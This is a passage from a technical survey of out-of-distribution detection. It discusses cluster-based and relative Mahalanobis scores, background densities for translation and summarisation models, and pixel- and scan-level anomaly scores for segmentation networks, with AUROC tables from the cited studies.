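K-means minimises the squared distance to the centres, so it splits the data along whichever direction reduces that distance most, which need not be the direction that separates the classes. In the earlier two-class example, the means are at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. If the standard deviation along the second axis is $s$ instead of 1, separating the classes reduces the mean squared distance by 9, while cutting both classes in half along the second axis reduces it by $0.64\,s^2$. K-means with two clusters therefore cuts both classes in half once $s$ exceeds about 3.8.

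For $s=5$, the cluster centres are near $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$, in the gap between the classes. The point $(0,4)$ gets a score of 0, whereas the class-conditional detector would give it 9.6. In real data, the second axis could be brightness or the scanner model.

Rescaling both directions to unit variance fixes this example. Separating the classes then reduces the mean squared distance by 0.90, while the wrong cut reduces it by only 0.64. The best fit of a Gaussian mixture with full covariances does not depend on feature scale, though the fitting procedure can get stuck in a worse solution.

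Splitting a class in two does much less harm than merging halves of different classes. The two parts still lie where the training data lie, so the main drawback is that each covariance is estimated from less data. A cluster can be useful for OOD detection without matching a class, as long as it has no large gap inside it.

### Text generators with several clumps of features

Text generation has no fixed set of classes, so it is a natural place to try clusters. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) plots the main principal components of the encoder features of translation models. The features form several separate clumps, which the paper presents as a case where a single Gaussian fails.

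The table compares AUROCs for a global Gaussian on encoder features and for Rainproof, which uses only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. One version of Rainproof measures how far these probabilities are from uniform. The other averages them over the whole output and finds the most similar average among reference texts.

| Shift | Global Gaussian | Rainproof, no references | Rainproof, with references |
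|---|---|---|---|
| Another language | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Another subject area | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Another kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The global Gaussian detects text in the wrong language fairly well despite the clumps, probably because such text lies outside all of them. It is weakest on changes of subject, such as medical or parliamentary text given to a model trained on other sentences. OOD inputs landing between clumps could explain this, but Rainproof also uses different information from the model. Fitting a mixture to the same encoder features would test the explanation better, but Darrin and colleagues did not do this.

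They also checked whether filtering improves the remaining translations, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With a threshold that rejected 20% of normal sentences, the global Gaussian removed 63% of those from another subject area, but the average BLEU of the remaining sentences fell from 46.2 to 45.4 because the model translated the unfamiliar subjects almost as well as the familiar ones. For other languages, where the model did fail, filtering raised the average from 50.1 to 55.3.

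### Using clusters to train the encoder

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) uses clusters to change the features rather than to fit the density. The method first clusters the training images with SCAN, which trains a self-supervised encoder and then a classifier that assigns each image to the same cluster as its nearest neighbours, while keeping the clusters about equal in size. It then fine-tunes a separate pretrained network to predict each training image's cluster. At test time it ignores the clusters and measures the distance to the nearest training image.

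The Mahalanobis distance is left out of the main results because a few wrongly assigned images can distort a cluster's covariance. The nearest-neighbour distance is less sensitive to such errors because it does not use the assignments directly.

The following results are for a ResNet-152 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network, unchanged | 0.865 |
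| Fine-tuned to predict k-means clusters | 0.873 |
| Fine-tuned with SCAN's own training objective | 0.893 |
| Fine-tuned to predict SCAN clusters | 0.933 |

The quality of the clusters makes a large difference. K-means clusters gave almost no improvement, while the SCAN clusters agreed with the true classes for 88.3% of images. Running SCAN directly on the pretrained network worked less well, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting what it learned in pretraining. To limit forgetting in their own method, they average the network's weights over five epochs.

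With a vision transformer, the method reached an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.984 for a similar method that used the true labels. Without the labels, the share of wrongly ordered pairs roughly doubles, from 1.6% to 3.3%. But the transformer was pretrained on a large labelled image collection, so the method still relied on labels, though not those of CIFAR-10.

The exact number of clusters mattered less. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with photographs of birds as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.991 with 10 clusters, 0.983 with 20 and 0.989 with 30, compared with 0.938 without fine-tuning. This task is easy, so the results are weak evidence of how much the number of clusters matters on harder ones. Cohen and colleagues also expect worse results when class sizes are very uneven, since SCAN assumes similar sizes, and when images do not show one central object. Medical scans often have both problems.

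### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The first use of a background density with Mahalanobis distances did require labels. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the global score from the class-conditional one:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

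In the rescaled coordinates used earlier, the term shared by the two scores cancels, which leaves

$$s_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left[(u_j-m_{cj})^2-\frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j}\right].$$

The relative score therefore uses only the directions in which the global Gaussian down-weights deviations. It gives the following scores in the original two-class example.

| Input | Class-conditional | Global Gaussian | Relative |
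|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| $(0,0)$ | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| $(6,0)$ | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| $(3,4)$ | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

For the relative score, the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs is about 2.8. This threshold flags $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$, which the global Gaussian misses, but not $(3,4)$, which the global Gaussian catches. The point $(3,4)$ gets exactly the same score as a class mean, and would do so at any distance along the second axis.

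### Why subtraction helped on near-OOD inputs

Discarding most directions can still improve detection if they contribute only noise. Ren and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. The two classes and the OOD inputs differed only in the first dimension, where the OOD inputs lay eight within-class standard deviations beyond the nearest class. The class-conditional score had an AUROC of only 0.831, because the other 1,023 dimensions add noise with a standard deviation of about 45 to a score that differs by 64 between in-distribution and OOD inputs. The relative score cancels that noise and separated in-distribution from OOD inputs perfectly.

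They found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The 120 directions of largest variance distinguished the two datasets, while the rest contributed similar amounts for both. The next table gives AUROCs for networks trained from scratch. The DNA task is to decide whether a short sequence comes from one of ten known classes of bacteria or from another class.

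| Training data | OOD data | Class-conditional | Relative | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative score was better than the class-conditional score every time, but on the two image tasks it was only slightly better than the classifier's own confidence.

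Ren and colleagues also report results for the global Gaussian alone, which show how much worse near-OOD detection is without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the global Gaussian's AUROC was 0.529, close to chance, compared with 0.749 for the class-conditional score. With CIFAR-10, it was 0.838 compared with 0.885. The earlier derivation would suggest a larger drop with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result also means that a score with almost no ability to detect OOD inputs can improve another score when subtracted from it.

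The gains depended on the features. With a pretrained vision transformer, subtraction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.931. Fine-tuning probably removes much of the variation that subtraction was cancelling. On the DNA task, however, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720 even after fine-tuning.

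Length normalisation put the class-conditional score ahead of the relative score in Müller and Hein's tests, which also weakens the case for using the relative score by default.

### The background as an unseen class

Linderman and colleagues give a second explanation of the background term, using the Dirichlet process mixture. Suppose that all classes have the same covariance and that their means are themselves draws from one broad Gaussian. A class that nobody has seen yet would have another mean from that Gaussian, so averaging over the possible means gives a broad density for its members. The odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one are then

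$$\frac{\sum_{c} N_c\,p(z\mid \text{class } c)}{\alpha\,p(z\mid \text{new class})}.$$

Linderman and colleagues prove that the logarithm of these odds closely follows the relative Mahalanobis distance, up to sign, scale and a constant, when classes are large and tight compared with the overall spread. With $K$ classes, the two can still differ by up to $\log K$, because the odds add up the evidence for all classes while the relative score uses only the best one.

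This explains why the relative score suits near-OOD inputs. CIFAR-10 images are much like images from additional CIFAR-100 classes, photographed in the same style. A corrupted image or a scan from a faulty machine does not come from the same population of classes, so we have no reason to expect it to fit the background better than it fits the known classes. The point $(3,4)$ is an input of this second kind.

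The explanation also shows how the method could be improved. The covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differ by more than sampling error can explain, so Linderman and colleagues let each class have its own covariance, using data from the other classes to help estimate it. They report improvements mainly when the classes have different covariances and few examples each.

### A background without labels

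Without labels, the relative score is zero for every input if one Gaussian replaces all the classes and the background is a Gaussian fitted to the same data, because the two distances are identical. The main density must therefore be more flexible than the background, or the two must be fitted to different data.

Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, make the main density more flexible. They go beyond clustering and fit a small Gaussian around every training point. For a new input $z$, their method finds the nearest training point $\hat z$, then the ten nearest neighbours of $\hat z$, and measures the local variance $v_j$ of each feature around $\hat z$. With $w_j$ for the variance of feature $j$ over all training data, the score is, apart from a constant and a factor of one half,

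$$s(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(z_j-\hat z_j)^2}{v_j}+\log v_j-\frac{(z_j-\mu_{0j})^2}{w_j}\right].$$

The first term takes the direction of a deviation into account. If the training data lie along a thin curve, two inputs can be equally far from their nearest neighbour while one continues the curve and the other lies off to the side. Using the local variances distinguishes these inputs, which plain nearest-neighbour distance would score the same. The last term is the background, a global Gaussian with a diagonal covariance.

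Ahmadian and colleagues tested the score on fine distinctions, such as between known and unknown bird species, using a vision transformer trained by self-supervision on ImageNet. They also tested it on a medical task, distinguishing lymph-node images with metastases from those without. The table gives AUROCs. "Local scaling only" is a closely related method without a background.

| Score | Birds | Flowers | Food | Lymph nodes |
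|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.660 | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.622 |
| K-means clusters with Mahalanobis distance | 0.637 | 0.816 | 0.591 | 0.688 |
| Local scaling only | 0.698 | 0.901 | 0.665 | 0.749 |
| Local scaling with background | 0.713 | 0.918 | 0.664 | 0.802 |

K-means clusters did worse than the nearest neighbour on two of the four tasks, so clustering did not reliably make up for the missing labels. The locally scaled scores did much better on flowers and lymph nodes. Removing either the local variances or the background from the full method considerably reduced performance on the lymph-node images, where useful differences are subtle. All the numbers are somewhat inflated, because Ahmadian and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the test data.

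Fine-tuning the encoder on the normal images without labels shrank the full method's advantage over the nearest neighbour. Averaged over one version of each task, the full method's score rose from 0.788 to 0.815, while the nearest neighbour's rose from 0.681 to 0.788. On birds, fine-tuning lowered the full method's score from 0.808 to 0.765. A simple distance may therefore be enough once the features suit the data.

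### Broad text as the background

The other option is to fit the background to different data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did this for summarisation and translation, where there are no class labels to begin with. They average the encoder's last-layer activations over all input tokens to get one feature vector per text. They then fit one Gaussian to in-domain texts and another to a broad collection of web text:

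$$s(z)=(z-\mu_{\text{in}})^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\text{in}})-(z-\mu_{\text{bg}})^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{bg}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\text{bg}}).$$

A high score means that the text fits the web data better than it fits the training domain.

Ren and colleagues do the same with the decoder's activations over the output. They fit the in-domain Gaussian using the human-written outputs in the training data, and the background using the model's own outputs from web text. Using the model's outputs removes the need for reference outputs and includes the odd text that models produce from unfamiliar inputs. For example, their summariser sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

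For the summarisation model, Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 of the BBC articles it was trained on and the other to 10,000 documents from C4, a large crawl of English web pages. For the English-to-French translation model, they used 100,000 sentence pairs from its training data and 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a web collection of translated sentences. The AUROCs below use the input features.

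| Task and OOD data | In-domain Gaussian | Minus background | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Summaries: other news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Translation: medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Translation: Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Translation: Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
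| Translation: law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |

Subtracting the background helped on every dataset except law, and it helped most where the single Gaussian was weak. It could add little on Reddit stories, which are so unlike news articles that the single Gaussian already detected them well. For summaries, the single Gaussian worked much better with output features, reaching an AUROC of 0.944 on CNN and Daily Mail, and subtracting the background then added only 0.014.

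The binary classifier is a logistic regression trained to distinguish in-domain features from background features. It often matches or beats the difference of Gaussians, and the two are closely related. If both Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms would cancel and leave

$$s(z)=2\,(\mu_{\text{bg}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z+\text{constant},$$

which is the form of score that logistic regression learns. Such a score looks along a single direction and ignores deviations that do not change it. With separate covariances, the difference of Gaussians keeps more information about how far an input has moved. In the summarisation experiments it placed other news publishers between BBC articles and dialogues, whereas the classifier gave news and dialogues largely overlapping scores.

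This ordering matters when choosing which outputs to show users. Across four summarisation datasets, the rank correlation with human quality ratings was 0.385 for the output-based difference of Gaussians, 0.213 for the classifier and 0.300 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under the model. But on BBC articles alone, the correlation was only 0.053 for the difference of Gaussians and 0.256 for perplexity. Summing these two scores' percentile ranks raised the correlation across all four datasets to 0.415.

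### When the background is wrong

A simplified case shows how the background changes the score. Let both Gaussians have the same mean and the same uncorrelated directions, with in-domain variance $\lambda_j$ and background variance $\nu_j$ along direction $j$. For an input that deviates from the mean by $y_j$, the score is

$$s(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}y_j^2\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_j}-\frac{1}{\nu_j}\right).$$

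Suppose the in-domain variance along some direction is 1. If the background variance is 100, deviations along that direction keep 99% of their weight. If the background variance is also 1, the weight is 0, so a background that resembles the in-domain data cancels the signal along with the noise. If the background variance is 0.5, the weight is −1, and an input that deviates along that direction looks more normal than the training data.

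This last problem can occur when the background lacks the relevant kind of OOD input. Such inputs are then far from the background too, so the score subtracts a large background distance from the distance that should flag them. The result depends on small differences between two covariances, far from the data used to estimate either.

The law texts probably show a version of this. The in-domain Gaussian barely separated them from normal text (AUROC 0.511), so the drop to 0.389 means they tended to lie farther from the web data than normal sentences did. They also shared slightly more vocabulary with the training data than held-out in-domain sentences did, and the model translated them better than any other test set. Accepting them is the right decision for a user who wants to catch bad translations, and the low AUROC partly reflects the choice to call law text OOD.

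Ren and colleagues tested the choice of background by replacing ParaCrawl with individual sentences from C4. On the input features, most AUROCs moved by less than 0.04. The largest changes were on law, where the AUROC fell from 0.389 to 0.269, and on a set of news discussions, where it rose from 0.866 to 0.916. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background data, but both collections are broad web crawls, so the comparison does not cover a narrow background or one from the wrong domain.

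For data other than text, a suitable broad collection may not exist. Ahmadian and colleagues tried ImageNet features as the background for their local score. This worked about as well as using the training data when the encoder was unchanged, but they warn that it works poorly when the training features are too far from the ImageNet features, as happens after fine-tuning. The background data must pass through the same encoder as the training data, and the resulting features must still be comparable.

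A user with a few real OOD examples can fit the background density to those instead. Sehwag and colleagues do this with one to five images from each OOD class, using altered copies of the images and shrinkage to make the covariance usable. This method targets a known kind of shift and does not protect against others. With any background, the plain in-domain distance is worth keeping as a second score with its own threshold, because it is already computed and still rises for inputs that resemble neither dataset.

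## Segmentation and object detection networks

A segmentation network learns to predict a class for each pixel, and an object detector learns to predict one for each annotated box, so the image as a whole has no single class. A street scene can contain road, sky, cars and people, and 20 classes can occur in more than a million combinations, too many to fit a density to each. The designer therefore has to choose whether to score pixels, regions, boxes or whole images before choosing the density.

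This choice also affects which density is suitable. Features of single pixels or boxes tend to form a clump per class, with gaps that a global Gaussian treats as normal. Averaging pixel features over an image gives roughly

$$\bar z \approx \sum_{c} f_c\,\mu_c,$$

where $f_c$ is the share of the image that class $c$ covers. An image that is half road and half sky then lies midway between the two class means, and it is a perfectly normal image. The single peak of a global Gaussian should therefore do less harm for whole images than for pixels or boxes. The drawback is that averaging can hide a small anomaly.

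### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for classifiers

The best-known density for pixels comes from DDU, a method for classifiers introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). Like the method of Lee and colleagues, DDU fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, but it gives each class its own covariance. It then sums the class densities, weighted by class frequency, into a marginal density, so estimating the marginal density requires labels.

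DDU also changes how the network is trained, to prevent feature collapse, in which the encoder gives OOD inputs the same features as normal ones. (Neural collapse, discussed earlier, is the contraction of each class to a point.) The network uses residual blocks, which output $x+g(x)$ for an input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L<1$, then for any two inputs

$$(1-L)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert\le(1+L)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

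The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights by their largest stretching factor, limits $L$.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DDU had these AUROCs:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy, ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

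DDU matched an ensemble that takes five times the computation. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of OOD photographs. With a wide ResNet, DDU reached only 0.632 and an ensemble reached 0.580. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU was close to chance at 0.517 and the ensemble reached 0.566. This fits the argument about feature collapse, but the two architectures also differ in other ways.

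Mukhoti and colleagues use the entropy of the class probabilities, separately from DDU's density, to detect inputs that are ambiguous but not unfamiliar, such as a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9. To compare the two scores, they used each to select which digits to label next from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled digits when they used density, but never got much above 50% when they used entropy, which favours ambiguous digits.

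### Applying the density to pixels

Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, treat every pixel as a separate training sample. For each class, such as "car", they fit one Gaussian to the feature vectors of all pixels with that label, wherever they occur. The weighted sum of these Gaussians gives a density for each pixel of a new image.

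Fitting separate Gaussians for each position would be impractical. With 20 classes and 256 features, the class covariances contain 1.3 million numbers, so repeating them for every position in a 512-by-512 image would take about 340 billion. Mukhoti and colleagues checked whether position matters by comparing class means at pairs of distant pixels. The means of the same class were much closer together than those of different classes. They attribute this to the last layer, which applies the same weights at every position.

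Treating pixels as independent causes problems because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. A class with 100,000 labelled pixels from 20 images provides far less information about its covariance than 100,000 pixels from separate scenes would. For the same reason, adding up the log densities of all pixels does not give a valid density for the image.

The experiment used DeepLab-v3+, a standard segmentation network, on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. A prediction with DDU took 264 milliseconds, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks and 1,577 for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. At most thresholds, DDU was also better at marking wrong pixels as uncertain and right ones as certain. In one photograph, the density was low throughout a large misclassified patch, while entropy was high only along its edges.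 But all the test images came from the ordinary validation set, so the experiment does not measure OOD detection.

### Unfamiliar pixels and wrong pixels

The main criticism of DDU is that low density is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong once conditions change. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on driving scenes. One test set was Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, with artificial corruptions added. The other came from the driving simulator CARLA, where they trained on midday scenes, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon and increased the rain. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separates wrongly classified pixels from correct ones, over all levels of change.

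| Score | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Class Gaussians with reconstruction training | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU did slightly worse than chance on CARLA, so wrong pixels tended to have a higher density than correct ones. The method in the last row uses the same kind of density but trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. Its much better result on CARLA suggests that DDU's poor result was due in large part to its features.

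These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the task is different. A road at dusk can be unfamiliar but still easy to segment, and an OOD detector is right to flag it. The two papers use the same corrupted version of CIFAR-10. DDU was better than the other single-network methods at telling corrupted images from clean ones, but at telling wrong predictions from right ones it had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for plain entropy. Postels and colleagues accept that feature densities detect OOD data well, but argue that the densities also respond to information in the features that has no bearing on whether a prediction is correct.

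*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) reports a similar weakness in methods that estimate uncertainty from a network's internal representation. A network trained on Cityscapes had an accuracy of 0.571 on drives in London, 0.538 in the New Forest and 0.394 in Scotland. For these methods, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 5.4% from London to the New Forest and by 27.3% from the New Forest to Scotland. For ensembles and similar methods, it rose from London to the New Forest, then fell in Scotland.

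Class probabilities or an ensemble are therefore a better starting point for finding unreliable pixel predictions, while a feature density is better suited to recognising that the scene itself is new.

### The best class or the sum over classes

A pixel can be scored by its most likely class alone or by the sum over all classes. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, chose the first option for laser scans of streets and landscapes, where the unit is a point in space. They describe each point by 14 geometric measures of its surroundings, such as how flat or vertical they are, and fit one Gaussian per class. The score is

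$$u(z)=-\max_c\,\log\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

They argue that segmentation needs non-overlapping classes, which the maximum provides and the sum does not. But they did not measure the difference, and the argument is weak for an anomaly score, which does not assign points to classes.

The two scores can't differ much if all classes have equal weight. For the eight named classes of the Toronto street scans, the difference is at most $\log 8\approx 2.1$, apart from a constant. Unequal weights can have a larger effect. Road points are 78 times as common as fence points in the Toronto test section, so weighting by frequency, as DDU does, adds $\log 78\approx 4.4$ to the anomaly score of a fence point relative to a road point that fits its own class equally well. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair leave the weights out so that the score reflects unusual geometry rather than class rarity.

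Their results also show a case where one Gaussian per class is too simple. The Dutch aerial scans consist of overlapping flight strips, and points are much denser where two strips overlap, so the same kind of roof has different features depending on where it lies. A single Gaussian has to cover both versions, which makes the class densities broad and hard to tell apart. Class labels do not help here, because the features form separate clusters within a class.

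The study tests whether errors occur where the score is high by marking half of all small neighbourhoods as uncertain and comparing them with the predictions of PointNet++, a network for point clouds. On street scans from Paris, 94% of the badly classified neighbourhoods had been marked uncertain. On the Toronto scans, only 42% had been, fewer than a random choice would give. Road markings probably explain part of this. They are as flat as the road around them, so their geometry looks normal, and PointNet++ missed nearly all of them.

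In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, Singh and Principe (2022) replace the class Gaussians with a kernel density at each pixel or patch. They then measure how sharply this density curves around a new feature vector, relative to its height. This relative curvature is larger where training data are sparse. The method allows several clumps within a class, but the kernel width becomes critical, as with the kernel densities discussed earlier.

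### A separate threshold for each class

Pixel labels can also improve the threshold. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of drug damage in microscope images of mouse liver. They adapted DINOv2 to segment healthy tissue and several known types of damage, then fitted class means and a shared covariance to the pixel features. They measured each pixel's distance to the mean of its predicted class, which a marginal density cannot do, and set a separate threshold for each class.

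Separate thresholds matter because pixels vary more within some classes than others. Suppose the squared distance averages 100 over all pixels, 400 for a varied tissue and 50 for a uniform one. A single threshold would either flag much of the varied tissue or miss unfamiliar pixels near the uniform tissue.

The system classified 0.16% of damaged tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as damaged. For the first rate, a lesion counted as detected if it received any abnormal label, which suits a safety check. On a stricter test, the system recognised 89.4% of unknown findings as unknown. These findings were dying single cells (near-OOD) and staining or processing faults (far-OOD). Graf and colleagues ruled out nearest-neighbour methods because these need too much graphics memory on such large images.

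### One Gaussian for whole scans

In medical imaging, users often have to decide whether to trust the segmentation of an entire scan. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) proposed a global Gaussian for this purpose in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently*, and González and colleagues tested it more widely in their 2022 study. The network is an nnU-Net, which configures itself for a given dataset and processes a scan in overlapping patches.

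1. Compute the pooled features of each patch at the end of the encoder.
2. Measure their squared Mahalanobis distance from the one Gaussian fitted to all training patches.
3. Assign that distance to every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) in the patch, with more weight at the centre, and combine overlapping patches.
4. Average over all voxels to get one score for the scan.

The network had learned from 160 chest scans of Covid-19 patients. The threshold accepted 95% of these training scans.

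| Scans to detect | AUROC, global Gaussian | AUROC, maximum class probability | OOD scans accepted by the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans from two other collections | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Covid-19 patients at another hospital | 0.93 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Other lung diseases, same hospital | 0.92 | 0.87 | 18% |
| Normal scans with added artefacts | 0.83 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Normal scans, stretched, rotated or moved | 0.89 | 0.56 | 24% |
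| Spleen scans | 0.96 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Colon scans | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0% |

The Gaussian did better than the class probabilities in every row. It was weakest on artefacts such as noise and blurring, which leave the anatomy unchanged. It also could not separate Covid-19 from other lung diseases at the same hospital, so its scores may have mostly reflected the hospital's scanner or patients.

The threshold rejects more normal scans than intended. The reported detection error of 0.09 for the first row is the average of the error rates on normal and OOD scans. Since the threshold accepted 4% of OOD scans, it must have rejected about 14% of the normal test scans, or five or six of the 39. A threshold set on training data is too strict for new data, as the earlier calculation for the global Gaussian predicts.

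Detection performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. For the first row, the AUROC was 0.96 at the end of the encoder, 0.81 in its first block and 0.50 in the last block of the decoder, which turns features into a mask. González and colleagues also found that the score sometimes disagreed with segmentation quality. The detector flagged many scans from other collections that the network had segmented well, and missed failures on scans from the training distribution whose lesions were unusually small.

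### Reducing the features before fitting

Medical segmentation networks have so many features that the covariance matrix is hard to work with even after some pooling. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland et al.) compares ways of shrinking the features of four liver segmentation networks. Without reduction, inverting the covariance matrix for one network took 2.6 hours, and the inverse took up 75.5 gigabytes. The average distance was 1,203 for training scans and about 1.5 billion for test scans, whether the network segmented them well or badly. With only 337 training scans, most of the variances in such a covariance matrix are meaningless.

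In their experiments, a scan is "OOD" if the network segmented it poorly, with a Dice score below 0.95 (0.80 for the second network). The table gives AUROCs.

| Network | Poorly segmented scans | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, pooled | Mahalanobis, principal components | Nearest neighbours, pooled | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, MRI | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
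| Swin UNETR, larger MRI set | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| nnU-Net, larger MRI set | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| nnU-Net, CT | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

On the MRI scans, the Mahalanobis distance worked much better with principal components than with pooling, while nearest neighbours did well with simple pooling. On CT scans, none of these methods worked well. The numbers are optimistic, because Woodland and colleagues chose the number of components, the pooling and the number of neighbours by AUROC on the test scans. The third row also depends on three well-segmented scans.

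A first version of the work, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), found that two principal components were enough to flag poorly segmented scans. This seems to conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's earlier finding that low-variance directions matter most for classifiers, but they had 50,000 images and 512 features, so they could estimate those small variances well. With a few hundred scans and roughly 100,000 features, keeping only the leading directions is safer.

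*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the features of normal medical images, then computes a Mahalanobis distance on the reconstruction errors. This distance gives more weight to errors in directions that are usually reconstructed well, whereas SubspaceAD uses the length of the error, which weights all directions equally. The method requires no labels and did better than distance-based and reconstruction-based baselines on three types of medical image. The features came from general image encoders, so the results may not carry over to segmentation networks.

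### What pooling hides

Average pooling can hide a small anomaly. Suppose a feature map has 16 by 16 positions, and an unfamiliar object covers four of them. In one channel, the object shifts the activation by five standard deviations, which adds 25 to the squared distance at each of the four positions. Pooling divides this shift by 64, to 0.078 standard deviations. If all positions varied independently, the pooled value would have a standard deviation of 0.0625, and the object would add about 1.6 to the squared distance. But if differences in brightness and content between images raise that standard deviation to 0.3, the object adds only about 0.07.

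Scoring each position and taking the maximum avoids this dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. To reject only 5% of normal images, a detector with 256 independent positions could allow a false alarm rate of 0.02% at each one. Averaging the few highest scores is a compromise that depends less on a single noisy position. The detector of González and colleagues scores patches, which preserves some detail, but then averages over the scan, which dilutes an anomaly confined to one patch.

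The predicted mask identifies the part of the image most relevant to judging whether a particular segmentation is wrong. Joham and colleagues compared DINOv3 features of the whole image with DINOv3 features weighted towards the predicted mask, using a single Gaussian fitted to correctly segmented scans. They ranked cases by the resulting score, accepted progressively more of them, and averaged the segmentation error among the accepted cases. The table shows how far this average exceeds that of a perfect ranking, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. They ranked prostate scans separately within each of five hospitals and averaged the results.

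| Features | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 7.3 |
| Whole image with the mask drawn on it | 7.7 |
| Weighted towards the mask | 4.0 |
| Weighted towards the mask, with the mask drawn on it | 3.0 |
| Shape of the mask only | 2.8 |

Drawing the mask on the image did not help when the features described the whole image, but weighting the features towards the mask nearly halved the excess error. With only 86 scans, the ranking of the last two rows is uncertain, but a few measurements of the mask's shape are clearly competitive with a large image encoder. However, if the network misses part of an organ, the weighted features barely cover the missing part.

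Joham and colleagues also ranked the scans from all hospitals together, which improved the whole-image score from 7.3 to 6.6. Segmentation quality varied greatly between hospitals, so a score that only distinguishes between hospitals can rank cases fairly well without detecting which scans fail within each hospital. A good result on mixed data may therefore be weak evidence that a score can detect failures in individual scans.

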